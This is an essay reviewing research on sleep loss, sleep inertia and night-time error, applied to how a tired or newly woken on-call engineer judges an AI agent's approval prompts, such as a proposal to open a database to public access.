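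A short sleep may also restore people's reaction speed before it restores their ability to hold back a wrong response. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still made more errors of responding when they should have held back. A full eight hours in bed restored both. An engineer who has slept for three hours after a very long day could answer a prompt at normal speed but still press Approve when they should hold back.

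### Is a tired approver like a drunk one?

People often compare fatigue to alcohol. In a driving simulator study, a night without sleep impaired drivers' ability to stay in their lane about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.07%, which is close to the legal limit in many countries. Cohen and colleagues note that in people who are chronically short of sleep, poor vigilance scores are associated with simulated driving as bad as that of drunk drivers.

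This is a good reason not to drive home after a night shift, but it is less relevant to approving an agent's actions. Keeping a car in its lane needs continuous attention, the ability that lost sleep damages most. A tired person and a drunk person can steer equally badly but differ in how well they judge evidence. Treating a tired engineer as if they were drunk could overstate the damage to their reasoning and understate their difficulty responding to new information.

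Converting hours awake into an alcohol level also ignores the body clock. Volunteers in Cohen and colleagues' experiment coped remarkably well in the biological afternoon, even after a very long time awake. An average conversion also doesn't fit everyone, because people differ consistently in how well they cope with long hours awake. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how many hours awake make an engineer unfit to approve a change.

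### When the facts change

For years, laboratory tests seemed to show that sleep loss did little harm to decision-making, but investigations of real disasters kept finding tired operators. Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback Blunting*, suspected that the tests lacked an important feature of real emergencies, the need to adjust to the results of one's own actions.

Researchers recruited 26 adults and kept half of them awake for 62 hours. The participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They earned pretend money for responding to some numbers, were supposed to hold back on the rest, and lost money for errors. They had to learn from the results which numbers to respond to. The researchers then swapped the two sets without warning.

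Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, an account from the researchers' university, reports that rested people caught on to the reversal within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleepless group had almost no success even after 40. They had also found the original rule harder to learn, but they had much more trouble with the reversal.

Whitney and colleagues found that sleepless participants had more lapses in attention, but missing feedback during these lapses could not account for their failure to adapt. In a separate experiment, researchers hid parts of the task from rested people to imitate lapses, and this didn't reproduce the pattern. The sleepless participants' skin also reacted less to the results of their choices, a sign that good and bad outcomes had less emotional effect on them. They may have registered an error without changing what they did next.

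In *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* (2023), Whitney and colleagues propose that lost sleep makes it harder to connect a choice with its outcome in memory. This would explain why tired people can solve a self-contained logic problem but struggle with tasks where they must learn from the results of earlier choices. The proposal fits the evidence well, although attention may play a larger part than they allowed. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024) suggests that lost sleep may lead to poor decisions about risk partly by reducing attention.

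In the database example, suppose the engineer approves public access at 3:00 and the web application starts working again. At 3:10, an alert shows an unfamiliar service reading customer records. The restored connection suggested that the fix had worked, but the alert is a reason to reverse it at once. A tired engineer might read and understand the alert but still approve the agent's next step as though nothing had changed.

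Several short nights might lead people to give good news more weight. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025) found that people who were short of sleep tended to chase immediate rewards. It suggests that they put less effort into combining feedback over time but still responded to positive results. If that applies to incidents, a tired approver could give a green status light more weight than a series of smaller warnings.

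An engineer at 3 a.m. has usually been awake for far less than 62 hours and has more than a second to answer. But a later experiment with 19 people found the same difficulty after 30.5 hours awake, and the 2024 study reports poorer use of negative feedback eight hours into sleep deprivation. None of these experiments shows how far extra time to think would help. An engineer who stops to reread the whole incident might avoid some of the mistakes that participants made when forced to answer immediately.

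### Do tired people take more risks?

A tired approver could miss the danger in a proposed action, or see it and care less. Recent research only partly supports the idea that lost sleep makes people reckless. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies from 2014 onwards, with 2,276 participants in total. Sixteen found worse decisions after lost sleep and six found no significant effect. Nine reported riskier choices.

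These counts don't show how large the effects were, because the review didn't pool the results. The tasks ranged from gambling games to simulated driving, and half of the studies that found no effect concerned economic choices. In one study, men took more risks after losing sleep and women took fewer. Two others found that several nights of partial sleep loss affected decisions more than a single sleepless night. The review also notes that there is little recent work on one night of shortened sleep, the kind of sleep loss an engineer paged at 3 a.m. often has.

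Tired people may also choose differently without wanting more risk. Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, tested 29 people after a night's sleep and after a night awake. Participants chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble, such as $3 or a 50% chance of $8. They could see the chance of winning at a glance, but had to calculate the gamble's average value, which was the better guide.

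After a night awake, people relied more on the visible chance, which was easier to use, and less on the calculation. Their appetite for risk didn't change, and they didn't use less information overall. The shift happened only when people were choosing between possible gains, not possible losses, so it may depend on how someone sees the decision. An engineer who sees a change as a way to restore service is looking at a gain. For that engineer, a "low risk" label in the agent's prompt is the easy information, and working out which other systems could reach the database after the change is the calculation.

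## How well can someone decide just after being woken?

An on-call engineer who goes to bed at 11 p.m. and is paged at 3 a.m. may perform worse for the first few minutes than a colleague who stayed up, because of sleep inertia. Once that wears off, the engineer should perform better, having slept off much of the day's sleep pressure. In the experiment closest to an approval decision, people performed about half as well as usual in the first three minutes after an alarm woke them from deep sleep, and took about 15 minutes to recover.

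### How long does sleep inertia last?

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, is usually said to last 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* (Kovac, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020), although some studies found effects for up to two hours, even after a full night's sleep. In *Duration of sleep inertia* (2023), Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation safety agency. Most of the studies that measured duration found that it lasted between 0 and 35 minutes. The estimates differ partly because some researchers tested people every few minutes and others only every half hour.

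Brain scans suggest why someone can answer the phone before they can think clearly. Blood flow recovers within about five minutes of waking in the deep regions that support consciousness, but takes longer in the front of the brain, which handles much of our planning and judgement.

Sleep inertia tends to be worse when someone wakes during the circadian low or has already lost sleep. Fischer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had eight hours in bed per day returned to normal within 20 minutes of waking, while people limited to 5.6 hours were still impaired after 70 minutes. Both groups recovered at the same rate, but the short sleepers started from a lower point. An engineer near the end of a bad week on call is closer to the short sleepers.

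The third factor is waking from deep sleep, which Tassi and Muzet's review, *Sleep inertia* (2000), treats as one of the most critical. Deep sleep comes mostly in the first part of the night, so a page at 1 a.m. is more likely to interrupt it than one at 4 a.m. But 4 a.m. falls in the circadian low, so neither is a good time to wake someone. The evidence on sleep stage is less consistent than that on sleep loss, and several experiments have found no clear difference between stages.

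### Fighting fires from bed

In *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (Fire Code Reform Centre, 1997), Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck had 12 people aged 18 to 30 spend a night in a sleep laboratory. A fire alarm woke each of them twice, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming. Still in bed and in very dim light, they then played a computer game as a fire chief with one truck and one helicopter to protect ten houses and the surrounding trees. The wind changed during each round.

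Each round lasted three minutes. The score was the share of houses and trees saved, minus what would have survived if the player had done nothing. This table gives the average scores as a percentage of what the same people managed when fully awake:

| Minutes after waking | From deep sleep | From REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 | 74% | 75% |
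| 12–15 | 96% | Over 100% |

With so few people, the odd dip at 9 to 12 minutes after REM sleep and the differences between the two columns could both be due to chance. According to Fischer and colleagues' summary of the later journal version, full recovery took longer. Scores stayed somewhat below their best for the full half hour, although most of the loss had gone after 20 minutes.

Like an incident, the game requires the player to weigh options while conditions change. But the fires kept spreading while the player thought, so a correct decision made slowly earned a poor score, whereas an approval prompt usually stays open until the approver responds. The 51% therefore reflects slowness as well as bad judgement, and it doesn't mean that a newly woken approver would catch half as many dangerous actions.

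How sleepy the volunteers felt did not indicate how well they played. Thirty minutes after waking from REM sleep, they still felt sleepier than normal, though their scores had recovered well before then.

### Is it better to have stayed up?

*Effects of sleep inertia on cognition* (Wertz et al., 2006) compared the effects of having just woken with those of staying awake. According to Neuroscience in the News' *Sleep "Fog"* (2006), nine people slept for about eight hours, then added pairs of two-digit numbers at 1, 21, 41, 61 and 120 minutes after waking, and every two hours after that. At one minute they scored 65% of their best, which was worse than at any later point, including after 26 hours awake. Between 21 and 61 minutes they scored 83% to 86% of their best, according to Fischer and colleagues.

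These people were well rested, woke at their usual time and had practised the test hundreds of times, so being paged in the middle of the night could well have a larger effect. CU-Boulder's press release, *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation*, says that the worst effects generally pass within ten minutes. The experiment can't confirm that figure because it didn't test people between 1 and 21 minutes after waking.

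Studies of naps suggest the same. Fischer and colleagues found ten that compared people just after a night-time nap with people who had stayed awake, and in nine of them the nappers did worse. But twelve studies, including some of daytime naps, also tested people later, and in ten of those the nap had helped once the sleep inertia wore off. So a colleague who is still up might be the better approver at 3:02, but the engineer who slept is probably the better one by 3:30.

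### A plan that goes out of date

Horne and Moseley's experiment with junior officers, which Fischer and colleagues describe at length, is much closer to running an incident than adding numbers is. Twenty reservists with an average age of 21 each had 15 minutes to plan, on paper, a response to a surprise attack on their platoon. They worked from a map and written information, some of it irrelevant or misleading. About halfway through, they received new information that made their plan unworkable.

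Ten of the officers started at 3:06 a.m., six minutes after being woken abruptly and with less than three hours' sleep. The other ten slept until 7:30 and started about an hour later. Eight of the night group failed the exercise, compared with three of the day group. Four of the night group couldn't cope with the change of situation at all, while everyone in the day group could.

The night group did worse at separating relevant from irrelevant information and at using the cover and forces available. They were just as good at recognising threats and preparing an operation, which they had drilled in training. This suggests that a newly woken engineer could follow a familiar procedure well but struggle with a fault that doesn't fit it. In the database example, the hardest moment might come at 3:10, when the alert about an unfamiliar service casts doubt on the decision made at 3:00.

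The experiment can't separate the effects of waking from those of short sleep and the circadian low, since the night group had all three. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. has all three too, so the result is more useful for predicting how well that engineer will decide than for explaining why. The groups were small, and the officers had to produce a plan, whereas an approver only has to judge one. An agent that supplies the plan removes some of the work that the night group did badly, but the approver still has to notice when the plan no longer fits the situation.

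### Slower, or more often wrong?

For an approver, a slow answer usually matters less than a wrong one. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013) tested 11 people before bed and again on waking after 6.5 hours' sleep. Lapses of attention in a ten-minute test rose from 3 before bed to 7.7 on waking. People attempted fewer additions in two minutes, 25.9 instead of 30.6, but got almost the same share right. In a memory test, they heard a series of letters and had to say whether each one matched an earlier one. They were slower in the easy version, in which they compared each letter with the previous one, but no less accurate in either the easy or the hard version.

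Performance fell more on simple tasks than on demanding ones, the opposite of what the officers' results would suggest. The order of the tests may explain some of this, since the additions came last, when the inertia had partly worn off. Santhi and colleagues had also chosen people who said they needed at least an hour to feel fully alert. The four studies on task difficulty that Fischer and colleagues found were split, with two reporting more harm to simple tasks and two reporting more harm to complex ones.

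The evidence on speed is clearer. Among 21 studies that measured both speed and accuracy, 12 found that sleep inertia harmed speed more, eight found similar effects on both, and one found that it harmed accuracy more. An engineer who takes extra time may therefore avoid some mistakes. However, most of these tests, like the logic puzzles in sleep-loss research, supplied all the necessary information.

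People who respond in time can still perform poorly. In driving simulator experiments that Fischer and colleagues describe, people who had slept for four hours or less the night before dozed off in a self-driving car and then had to take over. Everyone took over within the time allowed, even when that was only 15 seconds. But they kept to their lane badly for the next three to five minutes, with deviations of up to 0.25 metres. In the same simulator, drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% deviated by about 0.05 metres.

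### Does the first suggestion stick?

An agent's proposal gives the approver a starting point, and a groggy person might not move far from it. Psychologists study a simple version of this called anchoring, in which a first number influences later estimates. People who are first asked whether the population of Rome is above or below a very high figure tend to give higher estimates of it afterwards. One theory is that people start from the first number and adjust away from it, but stop too early because adjusting takes effort.

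Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022), in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, predicted that waking people at night would make anchoring stronger. They randomly assigned 104 students and staff to receive a phone call between 2:30 and 4:00, either at night or in the afternoon. Right after the call, participants started an online questionnaire with 12 tasks. Some were factual estimates, some were negotiations in which a seller made the first offer, and in others participants chose their own starting number.

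The night group felt much sleepier than the afternoon group (5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21) and reported making less effort, but their estimates were no closer to the anchors. The only task with a significant difference was estimating how many babies are born in Germany each day, where the afternoon group was more strongly anchored. A separate statistical analysis, which can measure support for there being no effect, also favoured no effect.

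This result counts against the idea that newly woken people simply cling to whatever they see first. The test was fairly demanding, because sleep inertia, remaining sleep pressure and the body clock all worked against the night group. With 104 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a small to moderate effect, though it could have missed a very small one.

The result is weaker evidence about whether a newly woken approver would catch a bad proposal. The participants were guessing and had nothing to check their guesses against, whereas an approver can open the logs and may find a fact that rules out the agent's diagnosis. Making less effort did no harm in the anchoring tasks, but it could do a lot of harm if the approver doesn't open the logs. Frech and colleagues also point out that their tasks were simple, while sleep inertia seems to impair people most when they have to come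 up with new ideas or change course quickly.

Both groups showed anchoring, and waking people at night didn't add to it. If people rely heavily on an agent's suggestion by day, they could rely on it just as heavily at night and still miss dangerous actions.

### Five minutes to respond

Some on-call workers must respond within minutes, and city firefighters at their station have 90 seconds to put on their gear and get into the vehicle, according to Kovac and colleagues. Software companies set their own deadlines, so an engineer might have, for example, five minutes to respond to a page.

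Researchers often describe recovery from sleep inertia with an exponential curve:

Share of the effect remaining = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of minutes since waking, and τ is a constant that sets how slowly the effect fades. In Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021), in *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, the constant for how sleepy people felt was 20.2 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Estimates for performance vary more. Fischer and colleagues give 18 minutes for a short-term memory task and 70 for the addition task in *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness* (1999). The curves give these values:

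| Measure | After 5 min | After 15 min | After 30 min | After 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory (τ = 18) | 76% | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| Felt sleepiness (τ = 20.2) | 78% | 48% | 23% | 5% |
| Addition (τ = 70) | 93% | 81% | 65% | 42% |

On all of these curves, at least three-quarters of the initial effect remains at the deadline. The fire game suggests that recovery starts faster, since the loss after deep sleep halved between the first round and the second. But players still scored a quarter below their normal level at three to six minutes. An approver who answers on a phone from bed may decide within the first minute or two, when performance is at its worst.

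Some people respond without properly waking up. A firefighter quoted in *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* pressed the button on the pager and went straight back to sleep. If that button had been for approving an AI agent's action, the action would have gone ahead. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that ambulance staff blamed sleep inertia for an incident in which the wrong team went out to a call in a quite different area.

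Caffeine and bright light might help, but there is little evidence that anything people do on waking works within the first 15 minutes. If acknowledging a page and approving a change had separate deadlines, an engineer could acknowledge the page at once and decide whether to approve the change after waking up properly.

### Sleeping beside a pager

Being on call can also make people lose sleep before any request arrives. In a study that Fischer and colleagues describe, medical interns slept only about 2.2 hours on average during on-call nights, and their reactions were slow for about an hour after waking. The work itself presumably caused much of the sleep loss. The study tested each intern only once per morning, so the one-hour figure is less reliable than one from repeated tests.

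It is harder to show that expecting a call disturbs sleep. In the laboratory, expecting a loud alarm made no clear difference to how people slept. But a volunteer has much less to worry about than an engineer responsible for a live database, so expecting a call could still disturb the engineer's sleep at home. If worry makes sleep lighter, the engineer might be easier to wake, but the lost sleep would build up over the week and make later awakenings worse.

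Another simulation gave the most encouraging result for on-call work. Researchers woke people at 4 a.m., after an 11 p.m. bedtime, on two simulated on-call nights. On one night, a member of staff woke them gently. On the other, an alarm went off and they had to put on a firefighter's jacket and shoes and walk quickly to the testing room. Seven minutes after waking, their reaction times showed no sign of sleep inertia in either case. However, the test measured only simple reactions, and it began after the few minutes when sleep inertia is usually worst.

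### Some people wake up better than others

Over three laboratory visits, Lundholm and colleagues measured how sleepy 20 healthy adults felt on waking after 12 hours in bed, after six hours in bed, and after a 12-hour recovery sleep that followed 36 hours awake. Some barely noticed sleep inertia and others felt it strongly, and these differences were fairly stable from one visit to the next. People who felt worst on waking weren't reliably the ones who felt worst after a night without sleep. A company that picks on-call engineers because they cope well with late nights may therefore not be picking people who cope well with being woken.

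Lundholm and colleagues measured only how people felt, which may not predict how well they decide. Fischer and colleagues could compare people's ratings of how they felt with their performance in 30 studies. In 12 of these, performance suffered more than the ratings suggested, and in nine of those, people reported no extra sleepiness.

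## Do tired people accept automated advice more readily or check it harder?

Experiments have found both, and the result seems to depend mainly on whether people can check the advice. When a few clicks would confirm or rule out a computer's diagnosis, tired people checked it at least as carefully as rested people. When they had nothing to check it against, or when agreeing was the quickest way to end a request, they agreed more often.

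### A life-support system at 4 a.m.

The best evidence that tired people check automated advice harder comes from an experiment in Berlin, where 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Students could check it by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. For half of the students, the aid only diagnosed the fault. For the other half, it also carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis, which is very close to an approval gate.

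Each student did two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and one from 4 to 8 a.m., in either order. They got up at 8 a.m. on the day of each experiment, so by the night session they had been awake for at least 20 hours, like the day worker in our 3 a.m. example. The aid diagnosed 36 faults over the two sessions and got only the last one wrong.

At night, students checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day. They also took slightly longer to order a repair (22.7 seconds instead of 19.6). Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. The researchers called these probably their most surprising results.

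In the daytime group, the nine students who caught the error had looked at every reading they needed, while the seven who missed it had looked at 61.5% of them on average. Those seven had checked less and less as the session went on.

The difference of one error against seven is fragile because each group had only 16 people. If tiredness made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). One more error in the night group would have raised that figure to 11%. The results on checking use all 32 students, each compared with themselves, but the differences are modest.

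Such rates also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to sleep. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in earlier daytime experiments with a similar simulation. The Berlin daytime figure of 44% is typical, but the night-time figure of 6% is well below that range. I think this is decent evidence that tired people don't automatically trust a machine more, but weak evidence that they are several times better at catching its mistakes.

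The extra care made the night session harder work, by the students' own ratings, and slowed their answers to a routine communications check that they had to do at the same time. Students whose aid carried out the repairs found faults as quickly at night as by day while they had its help, but when they had to work without it for the last 40 minutes, they were much slower at night. An engineer who has relied on an agent through the night could have the same difficulty if it stops working and they have to take over.

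### Protecting the main task

The researchers explain this pattern with the psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model. According to the model, tired people put extra effort into whatever they consider most important and perform worse on the rest. Their main work can look normal while they have less and less attention for anything else.

The theory also fits a finding from the experiment by Clegg and colleagues, in which people missed warning lights at 5 a.m. when another task was difficult. Participants in earlier research had rated watching those lights as boring and unimportant. Performance on the more demanding tasks, which people presumably found more engaging, hardly suffered.

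But the theory doesn't specify in advance whether checking a machine's advice is part of the main task. In earlier research on sleep loss, operators kept up their handling of faults but looked at fewer readings while monitoring. On that basis, the Berlin researchers had thought tired students might save effort by checking the aid less. The theory could have explained less checking as well, so it explains results better than it predicts what an approver would do.

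For the engineer with the broken database connection, the main task might be getting the application working again. A tired engineer could then neglect to check whether the agent has chosen a safe way to do it. An engineer who sees the approval itself as the job is closer to the Berlin students.

### More checking, but no better diagnosis

Clegg and colleagues had 49 people use the same life-support simulation at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to check the automated aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group took no more than usual.

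This extra work didn't lead to better repairs. When the aid was wrong, 17% of participants' repair attempts were correct on average, with no clear difference between the two groups. The figure was 89% when the aid was right and 66% in the last test, when it gave no diagnosis. Wrong advice therefore seems to have been worse than no advice, although by the last test participants had also had more practice and had seen the aid fail.

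Training is the most likely reason extra checking helped in Berlin but not in the later experiment. The Berlin students practised for four hours, learned to identify faults by hand and then passed a test on another day. Without the aid, they diagnosed 92% to 96% of faults correctly. The later participants had about 45 minutes of instruction and practice on this task, so they could open the right gauge and still not know what a wrong diagnosis would look like.

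Manzey and colleagues describe three ways people end up following bad automated advice. They may not check enough, they may see the contrary evidence and trust the aid anyway, or they may look at the evidence without taking it in. Checking more solves only the first problem. Lapses of attention could make the third worse at night, so a company that counts how many logs an approver opens might overestimate how well the approver reviews them.

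The two groups noticed faults equally quickly, taking about 6.7 seconds to start investigating. A prominent alarm alerted them to faults, so they didn't have to do the dull watching that tired people do worst. A pager also alerts an on-call engineer to a problem, but it doesn't show which part of the agent's proposal is dangerous.

The 5 a.m. participants were probably also less tired than the Berlin students. The meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues suggests that the body clock impairs performance more when people have also lost sleep, so this experiment is weak evidence about how someone would perform at the end of a 20-hour day.

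### Steady accuracy, misplaced confidence

An experiment with people trained for the job found no clear change in either direction. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software circled possible targets of the main type, sometimes wrongly, and the operator had to click Accept or Reject for each one.

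Each operator did one session without the software while rested, either at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m., and the other three with it:

| With the software's help | Rested | About 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

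If we treat wrong cues as bad proposals, operators caught 73% of them when rested and 77% to 79% when tired. The difference is small enough to be chance. Operators also worked faster as the night went on, apparently without becoming less accurate.

The tired sessions always came last, though, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. The Berlin experiment avoided this problem by having half of the students do the night session first. Smith and colleagues also had no tired session without the software, so they can't tell whether it protected anyone's performance. They think expertise and learning are better explanations, partly because operators in their earlier research had maintained their performance overnight without any cues.

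The operators did get worse at judging when they were right. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Their confidence in correct detections hardly changed, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 when rested to 2.46 the next morning. They were still more confident in correct detections than in false alarms, but by a smaller margin. An approver's confidence in an action may therefore be less reliable after a night awake than by day.

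Operators' trust in the software fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, although its reliability didn't change and they kept accepting about the same share of its cues. Repeated exposure to its errors may have lowered their trust as much as fatigue did. Either way, asking engineers how much they trust an agent won't show how often they approve its proposals.

### When there is nothing to check

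People who can't check advice do seem to lean on it more after a sleepless night. For Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, 96 students estimated the distances between pairs of European cities by air. They made a first guess, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

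Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Students who had been awake for 24 hours gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for those who had slept. A weight of 50% means that someone who guesses 400 km and sees advice of 500 km settles on 450 km.

Students knew how well each of the two advisors had done on the task before. One had ranked 7th out of 100 people and the other 52nd. Sleepless students gave the better advisor's advice a weight of 53%, compared with 47% among rested students, a difference that could be chance. The gap was clearer for the weaker advisor, at 34% compared with 22%. Every piece of advice came with the advisor's name, so the sleepless students can't simply have mixed the two up.

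Relying more on advice can be a sensible response to being tired. The sleepless students' own first guesses were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for rested students, although that difference could be due to chance. With the better advisor's help, both groups were off by about 23%. With the weaker advisor, the sleepless students relied on the advice more but showed no sign of benefiting more from it.

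A tired engineer might therefore lose little by deferring to a very good agent on most requests. But the approval gate is there to catch the agent's occasional mistakes, and an engineer who goes along with the agent will miss them.

Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired people may be less confident in their own judgement, or less able to resist influence, but the experiment didn't measure either. The advice came from people, not a computer. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of tiredness, since Frech and colleagues found that waking people at night didn't strengthen anchoring.

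### Agreeing to get it over with

Tired people may also agree to something they have good reason to think is false. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016), 88 students did a series of computer tasks, with repeated warnings that pressing the Escape key could destroy the researchers' data. About a week after the first session, half slept in the laboratory and half stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key during the first session.

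Half of the sleepless students (22 of 44) signed when first asked, compared with 18% of the rested ones (8 of 44). Those who refused saw the statement again immediately, with more encouragement to sign. After this second request, 68% of the sleepless students and 39% of the rested ones had signed.

This matters for approval because an agent may ask again after a refusal. Of the 22 sleep-deprived students who refused the first request, 8 (36%) agreed to the second, as did 9 of the 36 rested students (25%). That difference could easily be chance, so most of the effect of sleep loss came from the first request. But because some students in both groups gave in when asked again, an engineer who refuses to open the database and gets a nearly identical proposal five minutes later is at some risk of agreeing, tired or not.

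All but two of the students passed a check that they were reading and understanding the materials, and leaving those two out made no difference. Sleep loss had a larger effect on people who tended to give quick, intuitive but wrong answers to trick puzzles. People who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 out of 7 had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whichever group they were in. A high rating could therefore be a useful warning sign in an approver, although other sleep experiments show that a low rating does not reliably rule out impairment.

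Unlike the students, an engineer approving a change to a live system can open the logs and knows that a bad change could cause an outage. The students had only their memory to go on, faced pressure from the research staff and didn't know what would happen if they signed. The closest similarity is that signing, like clicking Approve, makes the request go away.

Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary. They suggest that tired people may give in either to escape a tiring situation or because poor concentration and memory leave them open to persuasion. The first explanation seems more relevant to an engineer who wants to go back to bed.

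### Which conditions does an approver share?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison proves why their results conflict. Still, the results line up fairly well with what people could check and how well they knew the task:

| Experiment | Could people check? | Preparation | When tired or tested early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin simulation | Yes, in a few clicks | Four hours' practice, then a test | Checked more and made fewer errors |
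| Clegg and colleagues | Yes, in a few clicks | About 45 minutes | Checked more but diagnosed no better |
| Smith and colleagues | Yes, by studying the image | Trained for the job | Accepted wrong cues about as often |
| Häusser and colleagues | No | None | Gave advice more weight |
| Frenda and colleagues | Only from memory | None | Signed more often |

An experienced on-call engineer has the training, and the pager provides the alarm. But they may not have been explicitly warned, as participants in both life-support experiments were, that the aid could be wrong and that they should verify its diagnosis. A company could easily add this warning. Seeing the agent fail may work better still, since Manzey and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it work. An engineer whose agent has been right for months has not recently seen it fail.

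Checking an agent is usually much more work than checking the simulated aid. Verifying a diagnosis in the simulation took two to four readings for most faults, and the students did it in about 20 seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about twice as long when they had a full log of an agent's actions. In the one by Dissanayake and colleagues, they took several minutes to deal with a hidden coding defect. So a tired person who is willing to make three more clicks to check the aid may not be willing to read an agent's logs for ten minutes.

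On-call engineers also have more reason to skip checks than the students in the Berlin experiment did. Each block of the experiment lasted 40 minutes whatever the students did, so accepting a diagnosis unchecked wouldn't have let them go home sooner. An engineer paged at 3 a.m. can often go back to bed as soon as the service recovers. The sonar operators are a partial counterexample, because they could finish early and did so without becoming less accurate. But they knew researchers were watching, and an engineer at home is usually alone.

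The number of requests matters as well. The Berlin students dealt with about one fault every seven minutes. The researchers suggest that checking may have helped them stay awake, and that the effect might appear only when people have a fairly light workload. The students' task was reasonably close to that of an engineer handling a single incident, but very different from that of a night-shift worker with a queue of prompts.

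Long, dull work can also change how people use an automated aid, even when they haven't lost sleep. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 131 people flew several simulated drones for two hours with an automated aid, and their engagement and performance declined. In a similar two-hour simulation, operators increasingly neglected the aid, possibly to reduce their workload. This neglect doesn't mean they checked its advice harder, and an approver who ignores a prompt leaves the agent waiting.

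Agents tend to recommend an action as well as give a diagnosis. In Berlin, adding a recommendation made no difference to how often students followed the wrong advice. But Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft, and wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether tiredness makes that difference larger.

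The form of the prompt could matter for a similar reason. Krizan and Curran note that people cope fairly well with mild fatigue when they can choose how to do a task, and worse when they have little control. A prompt with only Approve and Deny buttons gives a tired engineer little control, especially if they can't ask the agent for more evidence or postpone the decision.

None of these experiments deliberately woke people in the middle of the night and tested them straight away, so they are most relevant to a developer who has stayed up late or someone on a night shift. An engineer just woken by a page might want to check the agent's work as carefully as the Berlin students did but be too groggy to do it well.

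An engineer may face more than one of these situations in a single decision. In the database example, they can check one setting to confirm that public access is closed, and a trained engineer would probably do that as reliably at 3 a.m. as in the afternoon. Finding out whether the security team closed it on purpose might mean waking a colleague. If they don't ask, they have only the agent's recommendation to go on, much like the students guessing distances between cities.

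## What do night-time error records from control rooms and similar work show?

Most of these records show more mistakes at night, but the increase varies a lot. Injuries are about a third more common on night shifts than on morning shifts. Serious misreadings of medical scans rise only slightly overnight in some records, by about half in others, and not at all in one. The worst hour often falls outside the circadian low. Unlike laboratory tests, these records come from real work with real consequences. But staffing, the work and the workers can also change at night, and mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.

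### Decades of gasworks logs

The best-known record comes from a Swedish gasworks, where workers recorded meter readings around the clock. In the 1950s, Bjerner, Holm and Swensson went through decades of these logs and sorted tens of thousands of errors by hour. In *Shiftwork and Performance*, a review of field studies, Folkard reports that accuracy declined over most of the day, with a slight extra dip after lunch, then dropped sharply after about 10 p.m. and was worst during the night.

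The logs avoid several of the usual problems. The task was much the same at night as during the day, and wrong figures stayed on the page for someone to find later. The workers rotated through three shifts, so the same people took readings by day and by night. Reading a meter takes only one person, so thin staffing probably mattered little. Sleep loss and the body clock are therefore the most likely explanation for most of the night-time errors, though poor lighting may have contributed.

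A misread meter resembles one kind of bad approval, in which the engineer skims a prompt and misses that it names the live database instead of the test copy. It is less like misjudging whether a plan is safe. The gas workers had no plan to evaluate and no recommendation to resist, and a careless entry wouldn't have let them go back to bed sooner.

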